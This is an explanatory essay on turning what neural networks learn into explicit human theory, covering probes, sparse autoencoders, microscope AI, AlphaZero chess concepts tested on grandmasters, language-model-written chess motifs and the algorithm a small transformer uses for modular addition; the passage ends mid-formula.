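# Turning what trained networks have learned into explicit human theory

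## Implicit knowledge, explicit theory and the tools that connect them

A neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Networks translate between languages, play chess and predict the shapes of proteins, often better than any program people had written by hand. But a network can perform a task well without being able to state why its method works. For example, a translation network produces correct sentences, but no line in it states the grammatical rules that a linguist could give. Researchers have tried to extract such statements from high-performing networks in fields including chess, knot theory, planetary motion, medicine and human decision-making.

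Implicit knowledge is knowledge that a trained network can use to perform a task but that no one has written down as a statement. An explicit theory is a statement, formula or algorithm that people can read, check and apply without the network. Extraction is any procedure that produces an explicit theory from a trained network.

Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen (2017) gave a small example from typeface design in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*. They described a network trained on more than 50,000 fonts. Each letter was a picture of 64 by 64 pixels, or 4,096 numbers, and the network had to rebuild it from a code of 40 numbers. To make a letter bolder, they averaged the codes of some bold fonts, subtracted the average code of some ordinary ones, and added a little of the difference to the letter's own code. A naive program that thickens every stroke soon fills in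 the triangle at the top of a capital A. The network's bold A had a lower crossbar, and its strokes grew more slowly on the inside than on the outside, so the triangle stayed open. Professional designers do the same to keep the letter legible. Nobody had programmed that principle into the network. Carter and Nielsen called it "merely implicit in the model" and made it explicit by putting it into words after looking at the letters.

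### What training leaves behind

Most networks consist of layers. In the simplest design a layer takes in a list of numbers $x$, multiplies them by a table of weights $W$, adds a second list $b$, and passes the result through a simple curve $f$:

$$h = f(Wx + b)$$

The numbers in $h$ are the layer's activations, which become the next layer's input. After training, the weights stay fixed while the activations change with each input.

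Chris Olah's *Visualizing Representations* (2015) uses a standard toy example, a network that recognises handwritten digits. Each picture has 784 pixels, and the network has a single middle layer of 100 units and ten outputs, one for each digit. That makes 79,510 adjustable numbers (counting the $b$'s) and 100 middle-layer activations per picture. The ten digits are tangled together in the raw pixel data but much further apart in the middle layer, because the network has transformed the data into a form that makes the last step easy.

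Training sets the weights. They start out random. A program runs the network on examples, computes a single number $L$ for how wrong the outputs are, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers $L$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is all the weights together, $\nabla L$ is the slope of the error with respect to each weight, and $\eta$ is the step size. After enough repetitions the error is low. Nobody decides what a given weight should stand for. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Many settings of the weights would fit the same examples equally well, and a learner's tendency to arrive at some of these settings rather than others is its inductive bias.

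A trained network is much easier to inspect than a brain, because anyone who has the weights can record every activation and change any of them. But the 79,510 numbers in the digit network, or the many billions in a large language model, are not a theory of digits or of language, just as a scan of Kasparov's brain would not be a chess book.

### Tools for getting from one to the other

The simplest tool is a probe, a small model trained to predict a chosen property from a network's activations. To find out whether a language model tracks grammatical number, a researcher runs it on a few thousand sentences, records the activations $h$ at one layer, labels each subject singular or plural, and fits a classifier such as $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the classifier does well on new sentences, that layer contains information about grammatical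 number. However, the network may not use that information, and a probe can only detect properties that researchers think to test for.

Sparse autoencoders need no such list of guesses. Single units in a network are hard to name because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits the activations into many features, few of them active at once, which are often easier to name. In the standard version it computes features $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and rebuilds the activations from them as $\hat{h} = W_d z + b_d$. Training minimises

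$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction, and the right-hand term penalises having many features active. In a language model, one feature might be active on passages about money and another on French. A person or another language model reads the passages that activate a feature and proposes a name for it. The method scales to millions of features but is somewhat unstable. Barez and colleagues discuss how two runs from different random starts can return different features, so even a feature with a clear name is still only a candidate.

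To learn whether the network uses a candidate, researchers change an internal part of the network and observe how its output changes, a method called causal intervention. Suppose the probe for grammatical number picked out one direction in the activations. If deleting that direction makes the model start writing "the dogs barks", the model was relying on it. Barez and colleagues use the word "mechanistic" only for work that both looks inside a network and intervenes there. They also caution that changing a behaviour by an intervention is much weaker evidence than identifying the mechanism that produces it.

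Feature attribution starts from the input instead. It scores how much each feature, which here means a piece of the input such as a pixel or a blood reading, contributed to a particular output. The simplest version computes how steeply the output changes as that feature changes. Laid over a picture, the scores form a saliency map. On a chest X-ray, high scores over a shadow in the lung suggest that the shadow drove the diagnosis, while high scores over the hospital's label in the corner suggest that the network has found a shortcut. The map shows where the evidence came from, but not how the network used it.

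Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits given numbers, which can be measurements or a network's own outputs. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, describe two main ways to search. Genetic programming builds formulas from pieces such as addition, multiplication and sines, then makes new formulas from the better ones. Sparse regression starts with a fixed library of candidate terms and looks for the fewest that fit the data adequately. A longer formula can nearly always fit a little better, so researchers compare error against length and look for the point beyond which extra length barely reduces the error. An autoencoder can make the search easier by first reducing the data to a few variables. For example, it can reduce each frame of a video of a swinging pendulum to two numbers, the angle $\theta$ and its rate of change. A search over the raw pixels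 would have no chance of finding the pendulum's law of motion, but a search over those two numbers has a fair chance of returning the textbook form $\ddot{\theta} = -(g/\ell)\sin\theta$, where $g$ is gravity and $\ell$ is the pendulum's length.

Distillation means training a simpler model to reproduce a larger one's answers. A bank might fit a decision tree with a dozen branches to the answers of a big credit-scoring network, and a loan officer could read the tree. But the tree may compute those answers differently from the network.

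### Microscope AI

In the 1990s, researchers were already trying to extract explicit theory from trained networks by turning small networks that process sequences into finite-state automata, which are tables of rules for moving from one state to the next. Olah and the people around him proposed making this kind of extraction a principal use of advanced AI. In 2015 he compared a network to a telescope. Astronomers learn something about a telescope from the way it magnifies the sky but, more remarkably, they learn about the stars. Olah went further and held that understanding a model has to imply understanding the data it works on.

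Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described the idea, by then called microscope AI, in the 2019 post *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do). In the comments, Olah confirmed the account, credited the thinking of Carter and Nielsen, and said that Nick Cammarata had coined the term. In microscope AI, researchers train a model to predict some body of data and inspect it to find out what it learned, so that people can act on that knowledge instead of putting the model itself to work. Olah's example was Google Translate. Most users want its translations, but a microscope would give them the linguistic knowledge inside the model, which no translation displays.

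The motive was safety, because much of the worry about advanced AI concerns agents, systems that choose actions in pursuit of a goal, and a model that people only read takes no actions. Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) therefore has developers check, while the model learns to predict, that it isn't performing optimisation, meaning a search for whatever scores best on some objective. He was unsure that anyone could separate prediction from optimisation. A good predictor will probably contain a world model, an internal representation of how an environment works and changes. If people can query that world model for the best action for an agent in a given situation, answering seems to require the kind of search the developers wanted to exclude.

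Microscopes might also go unused. Olah himself thought they were unlikely to compete with agents, and most of his hopes for interpretability lay elsewhere, chiefly in auditing models before release. Hubinger thought they could be useful where a small number of high-quality decisions matter, such as in running a company or directing research. He saw little use for them in work that needs fine motor control or involves very many decisions, each worth too little to pay a person to make.

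The usual reason to expect new knowledge from inspecting a trained network is its performance. If a network beats every tool that people have designed for a scientific problem, it presumably represents something about the problem that people don't yet know. A network that predicts how proteins fold may represent regularities of folding that no biochemist has written down, and one that reads scans better than a radiologist may respond to signs of disease that have no name. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because a network can also perform better by combining thousands of weak cues that can't be condensed into a statement, or by exploiting a quirk of the test. Barez and colleagues note that two models with identical behaviour may run on radically different computations, one relying on robust regularities and the other on brittle shortcuts.

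A larger hope is that this argument extends to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Some questions in alignment are foundational, such as what an agent is or what human values are, and have no agreed explicit answer. Training might put workable answers into a network anyway. A network that predicts human choices well has to contain something that functions as a theory of what people want. So does a reward model, which is a network trained on people's comparisons to score how much they would approve of an output. An agent that plans well has to contain something that functions as a theory of planning. If training does produce such answers, people might read them out afterwards, much as Carter and Nielsen read a rule about the letter A out of a font model. Less of the philosophy would then have to come first, although one school of thought holds that people should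 work the answers out by hand before they build very capable systems. Whether human values can be read out of a network in this way is very much in dispute.

### Three tests for an extracted theory

Any account drawn from a network can be judged on whether it is faithful to the model, whether it is true of the world, and whether people can use it. An account can meet any one of these criteria without meeting the others, and much confusion comes from assuming otherwise.

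An account is faithful to the model when it correctly describes how the network reaches its outputs. Olah imagined people turning the network into readable code, much like decompiling a program, with a result perhaps as long as the Linux kernel, which has millions of lines. Gabriel Goh, his colleague at OpenAI, suggested a working definition in the comments under Hubinger's post, that the readable version should be able to replace the original network with no effect on its final accuracy. This is a demanding test of behaviour, but a distilled copy could pass it while computing its answers in some other way. Interventions give stronger evidence, because someone with the right account should be able to predict what breaks when a particular part is disabled. Without such checks, an explanation may only sound right. Vinuesa and colleagues single out after-the-fact justifications that mimic human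 reasoning as a source of false understanding.

An account is true of the world when it correctly describes the subject of the network's training data. Carter and Nielsen describe a case in which adding a "smile" direction to a face's code made the face smile but also look more feminine, because more women than men were smiling in the training pictures. "This model ties smiling to femininity" is true of the model, and the association also holds in those pictures. It is wrong as a claim about human faces, and further study of the network's internals would not reveal the error. Vinuesa and colleagues look for relationships that are stable under intervention in the world, which means changing one thing and checking whether the other changes too.

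Olah's pictures from 2015 fall on both sides of this line. One, made from a network's codes for Wikipedia articles, showed that a few broad topics (sports, music, films, species, science) take up a large share of the encyclopedia, which is a fact about Wikipedia. Another, from a network that translates English into French, showed that the code for a whole sentence depended mostly on its first word. Olah suspected that this was because the network was about to produce the first word of the translation. If so, the finding describes how the network works and teaches us nothing about English. A reading can also be wrong about the network and still lead to a truth about its subject. A mathematician may misread a network, form a conjecture from the misreading, and find a proof that does not depend on the network. Philosophers of science have studied how far facts about a model can count as evidence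 about its subject.

An explanation also has to be usable, and one that is mathematically correct can still match none of the concepts that a doctor or an engineer thinks with. Vinuesa and colleagues want explanations that people can reason with in new situations without redoing the whole computation. They don't require these explanations to be simple, since people manage nuclear reactors and airliners by combining steps that each make sense alone. In their example from turbulent flow, engineers used attribution scores to find the structures in the flow that mattered most, then trained a controller to suppress them. This worked better than training a controller to reduce drag directly.

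Olah expected this test to get harder as networks improve. He guessed that their concepts become crisper up to about human level, then stay crisp but become alien. When a reader asked about AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, Olah replied that it must contain abstractions human players lack, and he hoped people could understand them with effort. Daniel Filan, who reviewed the post about a year later, treated Go as a test case for the whole idea. Strong programs had changed how people play, especially in the corners, but players had learned this from the programs' moves and win estimates. Filan knew of no new Go knowledge that had come from looking inside a program.

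## AlphaZero's chess concepts taught to grandmasters

A group of researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, searched the activations of the company's AlphaZero program for chess ideas that human players lack. They then tested whether four of the world's best players could learn them.

AlphaZero suits the purpose because it learned without people. Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied largely on chess knowledge that experts had programmed in. AlphaZero began with the rules of the game and random weights, and improved by playing against itself. Its network takes in a position $z_0$ and computes two things:

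$$(p, v) = f_\theta(z_0)$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $p$ (the policy) gives a probability for each possible move, and $v$ (the value) is the expected result of the game, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Before each move, AlphaZero runs a tree search that explores many continuations, using $p$ to choose which moves to try and $v$ to evaluate the resulting positions. The search generally finds better moves than the network alone, so training moves $p$ towards the search's choices. Training also moves $v$ towards the actual result of each game. AlphaZero then plays the next batch of games with the improved network.

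### Human concepts in a network that never saw a human game

It made sense to check AlphaZero for known chess concepts before looking for new ones. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) did this in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* by training linear probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games. Some of the concepts they probed for were simple, such as whether the player to move still has both bishops. Others came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with hand-written formulas for concepts such as king safety and mobility. They fitted a separate probe for every layer of many saved versions of the network, so they could plot when in training and how deep in the network each concept became readable.

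For many concepts, the probes' accuracy was low until about step 32,000 of the million training steps, then improved fast. In the trained network, it rose through roughly the first ten of twenty blocks of layers and then levelled off. Probes on the raw board or on an untrained network were much less accurate, so training had made the information easier to read.

McGrath and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts $v$ from only the difference in piece counts. After about 128,000 training steps, the formula's weights settled close to the values that beginners learn, in which a knight or bishop is worth three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. This is a very small explicit theory extracted from a network, and people already had it. One of the team, Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007, studied games between successive versions before seeing the other results. He judged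 that the version at 16,000 steps had only a crude grasp of what pieces are worth and that the version at 32,000, which won all 100 games between the two, had a solid one.

In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black has two main replies on the third move that many experts now consider equally good. Across four AlphaZero training runs that started from different random weights, two networks gave about 90% of their probability to one reply, and the other two gave 86% and 89% to the other. The preference depended on the training run and is not evidence about which move is better, but someone who had inspected only one of these networks might have concluded that AlphaZero had settled the question.

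The probes also left a lot unexplained. Their accuracy stopped rising halfway through the network, so the later layers were presumably computing something outside the list of human concepts. When McGrath and colleagues broke the later activations into components without using labels, they could not interpret most of the components. They saw hints of look-ahead, which *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) examines in Leela Chess Zero, an engine similar to AlphaZero.

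Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, probed a transformer (the network design behind language models) that plays chess at grandmaster level without search. They looked for six strategic ideas, such as control of the centre. Their probes were right up to 85% of the time in the early layers, but typically only 50 to 65% of the time by layer 15 of 18 (50% is chance). They conclude that the deeper layers drift towards alien representations. A more mundane explanation is that a network about to output a move can drop information it no longer needs to choose one.

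They also tried 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting pieces, which makes memorised openings useless. Their best probes scored 4 to 11 percentage points lower, depending on the concept. They took this as a sign that the network relies on memorised patterns. That may be right, since the network plays far worse at Chess960. But the probes, like the network, had been trained on ordinary positions, so part of the drop may come from the probes.

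Other studies look at what the concepts do. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) takes the moves that each layer of Leela favours and measures which Stockfish concepts those moves would increase. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes Adam Karvonen's finding that a model trained only on written lists of moves represents the board and uses that representation. It also describes a single component of a small network called Maia-3 whose distinctive role is to suppress aimless knight moves. Any coach would recognise this idea, though I doubt any textbook has a chapter on it.

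### A search for concepts without labels

A probe needs labelled examples, which people can't provide for a concept no human knows yet. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) uses AlphaZero's search to generate the labels instead. It represents each concept $c$ as a vector $v_{c,l}$, a direction in the activations of layer $l$.

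The researchers first took two versions of AlphaZero that differ by 75 points of Elo, the standard rating scale, so the stronger would score about 61% against the weaker. From AlphaZero's games, they kept positions where the two versions disagreed about the best move. AlphaZero presumably learned late in training what separates the two versions.

For each position, the search yields the line of play that AlphaZero prefers and other lines that it rated lower. If a plan rests on some concept, that concept should be more strongly present along the preferred line. Schut and colleagues therefore solve

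$$\min \lVert v_{c,l} \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v_{c,l}^\top z^{+}_{t,l} \;\ge\; v_{c,l}^\top z^{-}_{t,l,j} \quad \text{for all } t \le T,\; j \le \tilde{T}$$

The activations $z^{+}_{t,l}$ are those of layer $l$ at step $t$ of the preferred line, and $z^{-}_{t,l,j}$ are those at the same step of a worse line that branches off at step $j$. $T$ is the length of the line and $\tilde{T}$ the latest branching point. Multiplying the vector by the activations gives a score for how much of the concept a position contains, and the inequality requires the preferred line to score at least as high at every step. The quantity to minimise, $\lVert v_{c,l} \rVert_1$, is the sum of the absolute sizes of the vector's entries. Minimising it drives most entries to zero, so the result uses as few of the layer's units as it can. (A vector of all zeros would satisfy the inequalities trivially, so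 a working version has to rule it out, for example by requiring a margin.)

For ideas that good play avoids, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. If the search rated two lines about equally, the pair is not useful, because AlphaZero's choice between them may be arbitrary.

Schut and colleagues searched for concepts in two late layers, 19 and 23. They had compared how many independent directions the network's activations occupy when it processes AlphaZero's games and games between grandmasters. In layer 19 the count was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters', and in layer 23 it was 6,771 and 6,544. They take this gap of 3 to 5% as evidence that AlphaZero's games contain something that human games do not. The gap is suggestive, but an extra direction isn't necessarily a useful idea.

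### Two filters

Many of the vectors represent something familiar or fit only the position they came from. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues tested whether another network could learn from them. For each vector they collected prototypes, other positions where the vector scores the preferred line above a worse one. The student network was the latest saved version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version less than 20% of the time. They trained the student to match the finished version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest.

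Student networks trained on prototypes of a concept improved much more than control students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student reached a level that takes 10,000 to 250,000 training steps to reach through self-play. This filtering stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

The other filter is for novelty. From the activations on human games Schut and colleagues computed a set of basis vectors $u^h_i$, which are building blocks that can be added together in different amounts to reproduce other vectors. They computed a second set, $u^a_i$, from AlphaZero's games. The novelty score of a concept is

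$$\min_{\beta} \Big\lVert v_{c,l} - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i u^h_i \Big\rVert^2 \;-\; \min_{\gamma} \Big\lVert v_{c,l} - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i u^a_i \Big\rVert^2$$

where $k$ is the number of building blocks allowed and $\beta_i$ and $\gamma_i$ are the amounts of each. The left-hand term is the error that remains after the best possible reconstruction from human games, and the right-hand term is the same for AlphaZero's games. A positive score means that AlphaZero's games represent the concept better. Concepts had to score above zero for every $k$ tried, and 27.1% of the remaining ones failed. Out of every 1,000 candidates, then, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

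I would not rely heavily on the novelty score. It compares two collections of games as AlphaZero's network represents them, and players may understand ideas that seldom appear in their games. The vectors also came from AlphaZero's games, so I expect those games to have some advantage. Whether an idea is new to people should be tested with people, as Schut and colleagues did with grandmasters.

### Four grandmasters

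The participants were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions of some kind. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts, in three phases. In the first phase, they tried to find the right continuation in four puzzles per concept. In the second, they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred lines. In the third, they tried new puzzles drawn from the same concepts. The puzzles were randomly split between the first and third phases, and the players weren't told which ones shared a concept. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles in all, counting the repeats.

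| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Reported gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 6 |

(Seven of 15 is actually a gain of about 9 points. The reported 6 fits seven of 16.)

One grandmaster apparently learned a concept, improving from none of four puzzles solved to two of four. In one puzzle for this concept, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural move by the usual principles. AlphaZero puts the bishop on g5, two squares further along the same diagonal. Black drives it away by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. The extra move helps White because the pawn on h6 weakens the Black king's position. A few moves later White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out better, a sacrifice that would lose without the pawn on h6.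 In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares to advance and sacrifice a pawn in front of White's own king. The grandmaster called the queen move useful and the pawn advance "not natural".

The grandmasters' scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues note that some puzzles may have been harder than others, that some concepts may be harder to teach, and that players sometimes overthink.

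### The missing comparison

Together, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the teaching and 24 of 51 after it, an improvement of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. But that standard error is hard to reconcile with the other results. If scores change by whole puzzles, and eight concepts rise while two fall, the standard error across the 13 concepts can't be below about 0.3. The gain is probably still statistically significant, but not by much. For any single concept, a change from none of four to two of four could easily be luck.

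The larger problem is that the published article reports no comparison group for the grandmasters. The student networks were compared with students trained on random positions, but all four grandmasters studied concept prototypes. They may have learned the concepts, or an hour with AlphaZero's solutions may have taught them that the answer to these puzzles is usually something strange, so they started looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues concede that such priming could explain part of the gain, but they think top players are less susceptible to it because they routinely look for non-obvious ideas. That's plausible, but the player who went from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12 was clearly not looking for the right non-obvious ideas at the start. Having a few more players study equally difficult AlphaZero positions with no concept in common would have helped separate the two explanations. Presumably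 nobody did this because current and former world champions are hard to recruit.

Another difficulty is that an answer was marked correct if it agreed with AlphaZero. AlphaZero is much stronger than any person, so its move is nearly always good, but it may not be the only good one. The Ruy Lopez runs show that a network can strongly favour one of two equal moves by accident, and a player who learned to predict such accidents would score higher without understanding chess any better. A different strong engine could have marked the answers independently.

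It's also unclear how much the search through AlphaZero's activations contributed. The grandmasters saw only positions and good moves, not the vectors, and players have learned from engines that way for years. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which broke centuries of convention about where to place a stone, as an example of a machine's play opening up new strategies for people who study Go. In the chess study, the vectors were used to select and group the examples. That may have helped, because a player can't study millions of positions. Measuring the benefit would require comparing these puzzles with puzzles picked from AlphaZero's games in a simpler way.

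### Examples instead of statements

Even if the grandmasters did learn the concepts, it would not follow that anyone had extracted a theory. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no written description, and that it isn't obvious what the bishop puzzle and the queen puzzle have in common. The labels they attempt are vague. They describe one concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", which is too vague to be much use to a club player. They also linked the new vectors to known concepts in a graph, where, for example, the concept behind the bishop and queen puzzles is connected to gaining space. This helps a little, but it describes the new concept only in terms of old ones.

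If the players learned anything from AlphaZero, it was implicit knowledge. It went from the weights of a network to the intuition of a few experts without ever being stated in a sentence that someone else could check. Chess coaches have always taught partly in this way, by setting puzzles on a theme, and it may be enough for winning games. But someone who wants to know whether an idea learned this way is correct, or where it stops applying, can only examine more examples.

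In their 2019 book *Game Changer*, Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan describe an explicit lesson they drew from AlphaZero's games, not from its activations. When the opponent has castled on the kingside, AlphaZero often advances the pawn at the edge of the board to h6, where it restricts the king. Anyone can read this lesson, try it, and find positions where it fails.

### Motifs written as programs

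Another approach is to use explicit rules from the start. Krishnan and Martens (2022), in *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics*, adapted seven patterns that an older program had learned, such as forks and pins, into logical rules that match a position and suggest a move. Anyone who knows the notation can read the rules, but when Stockfish 14 evaluated their suggestions over about 326,000 positions, all seven did worse than choosing legal moves at random. The suggestions were closer to those of an engine trained to imitate beginners.

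*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) uses language models to write the rules. In its method, BinProp, a motif is a short Python function that takes a position and returns true or false, such as whether the player to move is ahead in material. A language model proposes a motif, and a program runs it on 100,000 winning and 100,000 losing positions. The program keeps the motif if it holds at least one percentage point more often in the winning positions and doesn't largely duplicate one already in the collection. The results go back to the model, which proposes another motif, and the process repeats 100 times. To explain why an engine prefers one move to another, BinProp picks motifs from the collection that tend to hold after the better move and not after the worse one.

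For each of 100 test positions, Press and Golubev used Stockfish 18 to generate three groups of boards: those that can arise after the best move, those that can arise after a weaker one, and "nearby negatives", in which play starts with the best move but a later mistake loses the advantage. A motif's score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups, measured only on boards the model has not seen. This catches explanations that merely describe the board. For example, when asked directly for a general concept, Claude Fable 5 once produced a rule that checks for a White queen on d1 and a Black queen on a5, which fitted the examples but scored zero.

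Fable 5 averaged 3.1% with direct prompting and 29.6% with BinProp, the best BinProp result among eight models, all of which improved. For comparison, Press and Golubev tested an existing method that does read an engine's activations. It uses probes for 21 human concepts in Leela, then has a language model write commentary. This method scored 5.1% with Fable 5, though the score may understate its performance because another step had to translate the commentary into code.

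A score of 29.6% is still low. A function that guessed at random on every board would average about 35%, because it would get roughly half of each group right. This comparison is a bit harsh, since real motifs tend to hold on all of a set of similar boards or on none, and a single bad group is enough to make the score very low. Still, the result means that a typical BinProp explanation does not reliably separate good positions from bad ones. It's also uncertain which parts of the method matter. In shorter runs, three of four models did better when they proposed each motif without seeing earlier attempts or any feedback.

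Some evidence suggests that the score tracks chess knowledge. Press and Golubev built simple evaluators from ten motifs each, and those with higher-scoring motifs agreed more often with Stockfish about which continuation was better (a correlation of 0.66). They also asked fifteen titled players to compare explanations from the two methods without knowing which was which. The players preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 choices, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so they may have had no preference. Two players who judged the same question agreed only 63% of the time.

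BinProp's motifs are claims about chess that anyone can check on a new set of positions. In that sense they are much closer to an explicit theory than AlphaZero's vectors are. BinProp never looks inside the engine, and Press and Golubev don't present the motifs as an account of how Stockfish reasons. Most of the motifs describe familiar advantages, such as extra material, a pair of bishops or a safer king. A few are more distinctive. One of Claude Opus 5's motifs finds positions where the opponent's pieces are stuck defending against or blocking advanced pawns, which a strong player would recognise at once. A motif from the Chinese model GLM-5.2 counts material only on the sixteen central squares and requires a lead of two points there. It helps to predict who is winning, but a player who followed it as advice would lose pieces on the rest of the board.

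## Algorithms read out of networks that do modular arithmetic

To test their methods, researchers train small networks on modular addition and try to recover the procedure from the weights. They can check the result against a complete theory of addition, which they couldn't do for what AlphaZero learned about chess because chess has no complete theory.

The usual task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a twelve-hour clock. A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours ends at 1, because the count starts again after 12. Addition modulo 113 uses the numbers 0 to 112 and returns to 0 after 112, so 60 + 70 gives 130 − 113 = 17.

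In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on this task. The network took two numbers and an equals sign as input and produced a score for each of the 113 possible answers. It had one layer, with four attention heads (components that move information between positions in the input) and 512 hidden units. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 60 comes after 59. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

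The network soon memorised the training pairs but did badly on unseen ones. Its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this late, sudden generalisation grokking.

### Numbers as angles

Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network treats numbers as angles. For a whole number $k$, called a frequency, the number $a$ sits on a circle at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. At frequency 1, the numbers go round the circle in their usual order. At frequency 40, each step from one number to the next covers 40/113 of a full turn. For each symbol, the network stores the sines and cosines of these angles at a few frequencies. Later parts of the network add the two angles, $x = w_k a$ and $y = w_k b$, using identities from school trigonometry:

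$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$
$$\sin(x+y) = \sin x \cos y + \cos x \sin y$$

The last step scores every candidate answer $c$:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

Here $\alpha_k$ is the weight on each frequency. A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so every term peaks at the right answer without a separate step to handle the wrap-around.

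For 60 + 70 at frequency 1, the two angles are 191.2° and 223.0°, which add up to 414.2°. This is the same direction as 54.2°, the angle for 17. So 17 scores 1, but its neighbour 18 scores 0.9985, and a margin of 0.0015 is easily lost in noise. Adding frequency 40 with equal weight widens the margin to about 1.6. At that frequency 18 is 127° away from 17 and scores −0.61, so the totals are 2 for 17 and 0.39 for 18.

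Two frequencies are still too few. Three steps at frequency 40 make 120/113 of a turn, which is close to a full turn, so 20 scores 1.91, only 0.09 below the right answer. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they are weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores above 2.6.

### Testing the account

Nanda and colleagues found the first evidence of the algorithm by applying a Fourier transform, which splits a list of values into waves, to the network's stored numbers. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had appreciable size, and later parts of the network made significant use of five of them. A weighted sum of the five cosines in the scoring formula accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's scores.

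When they then deleted the five frequencies from the network, performance fell to chance. When they deleted everything else from the scores, the loss (the error that training minimises) fell by 70%, so the remainder was mostly noise. They also replaced 433 of the 512 hidden units with short formulas in the sines and cosines of a single frequency, which raised the loss by 3% and left accuracy unchanged. This comes close to meeting Gabriel Goh's standard that a readable version should be able to replace the original without affecting accuracy.

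The same account also fitted four more networks trained from different random starting weights, but each used its own set of three or four frequencies. AlphaZero's preferences in the Ruy Lopez similarly varied between training runs.

The account also helped to explain grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured two losses on saved versions of the network: restricted loss, with only the five final frequencies kept, and excluded loss, on the training pairs with those five removed. For the first 1,400 passes, removing the five frequencies did no harm, because the network was memorising. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while the loss on unseen pairs stayed flat. The general method was therefore already forming before performance on unseen pairs improved. That performance jumped later, as weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, removed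 what the network had memorised.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) studies simpler networks whose training data contained so many wrong answers that they got only 0.40% of sums right. It reads off the positions of the waves in their weights and uses them to build idealised networks, which get 95.8% right. An extracted theory can evidently work far better than the network it came from, although some of the improvement comes from the researchers' knowledge of what an ideal version should look like.

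### Clocks and pizzas

The trigonometric identities need products such as $\cos(w_k a)\cos(w_k b)$, and Nanda and colleagues traced these partly to the attention heads, which can multiply one quantity by another. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained some networks on addition modulo 59 with ordinary attention and others with attention fixed at a constant, so that the heads could not do this multiplication. Both kinds placed the numbers on circles, but those with fixed attention appeared to use a different algorithm. Zhong and colleagues named this algorithm the pizza and the earlier one the clock.

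The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle, which is

$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\cdot\left(\cos\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\; \sin\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find which line, or which slice of the pizza, the midpoint is in. For this it has to double the half-angle $w_k(a+b)/2$. Since $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, absolute values are enough, and ReLU units compute those easily. The score for each frequency becomes

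$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

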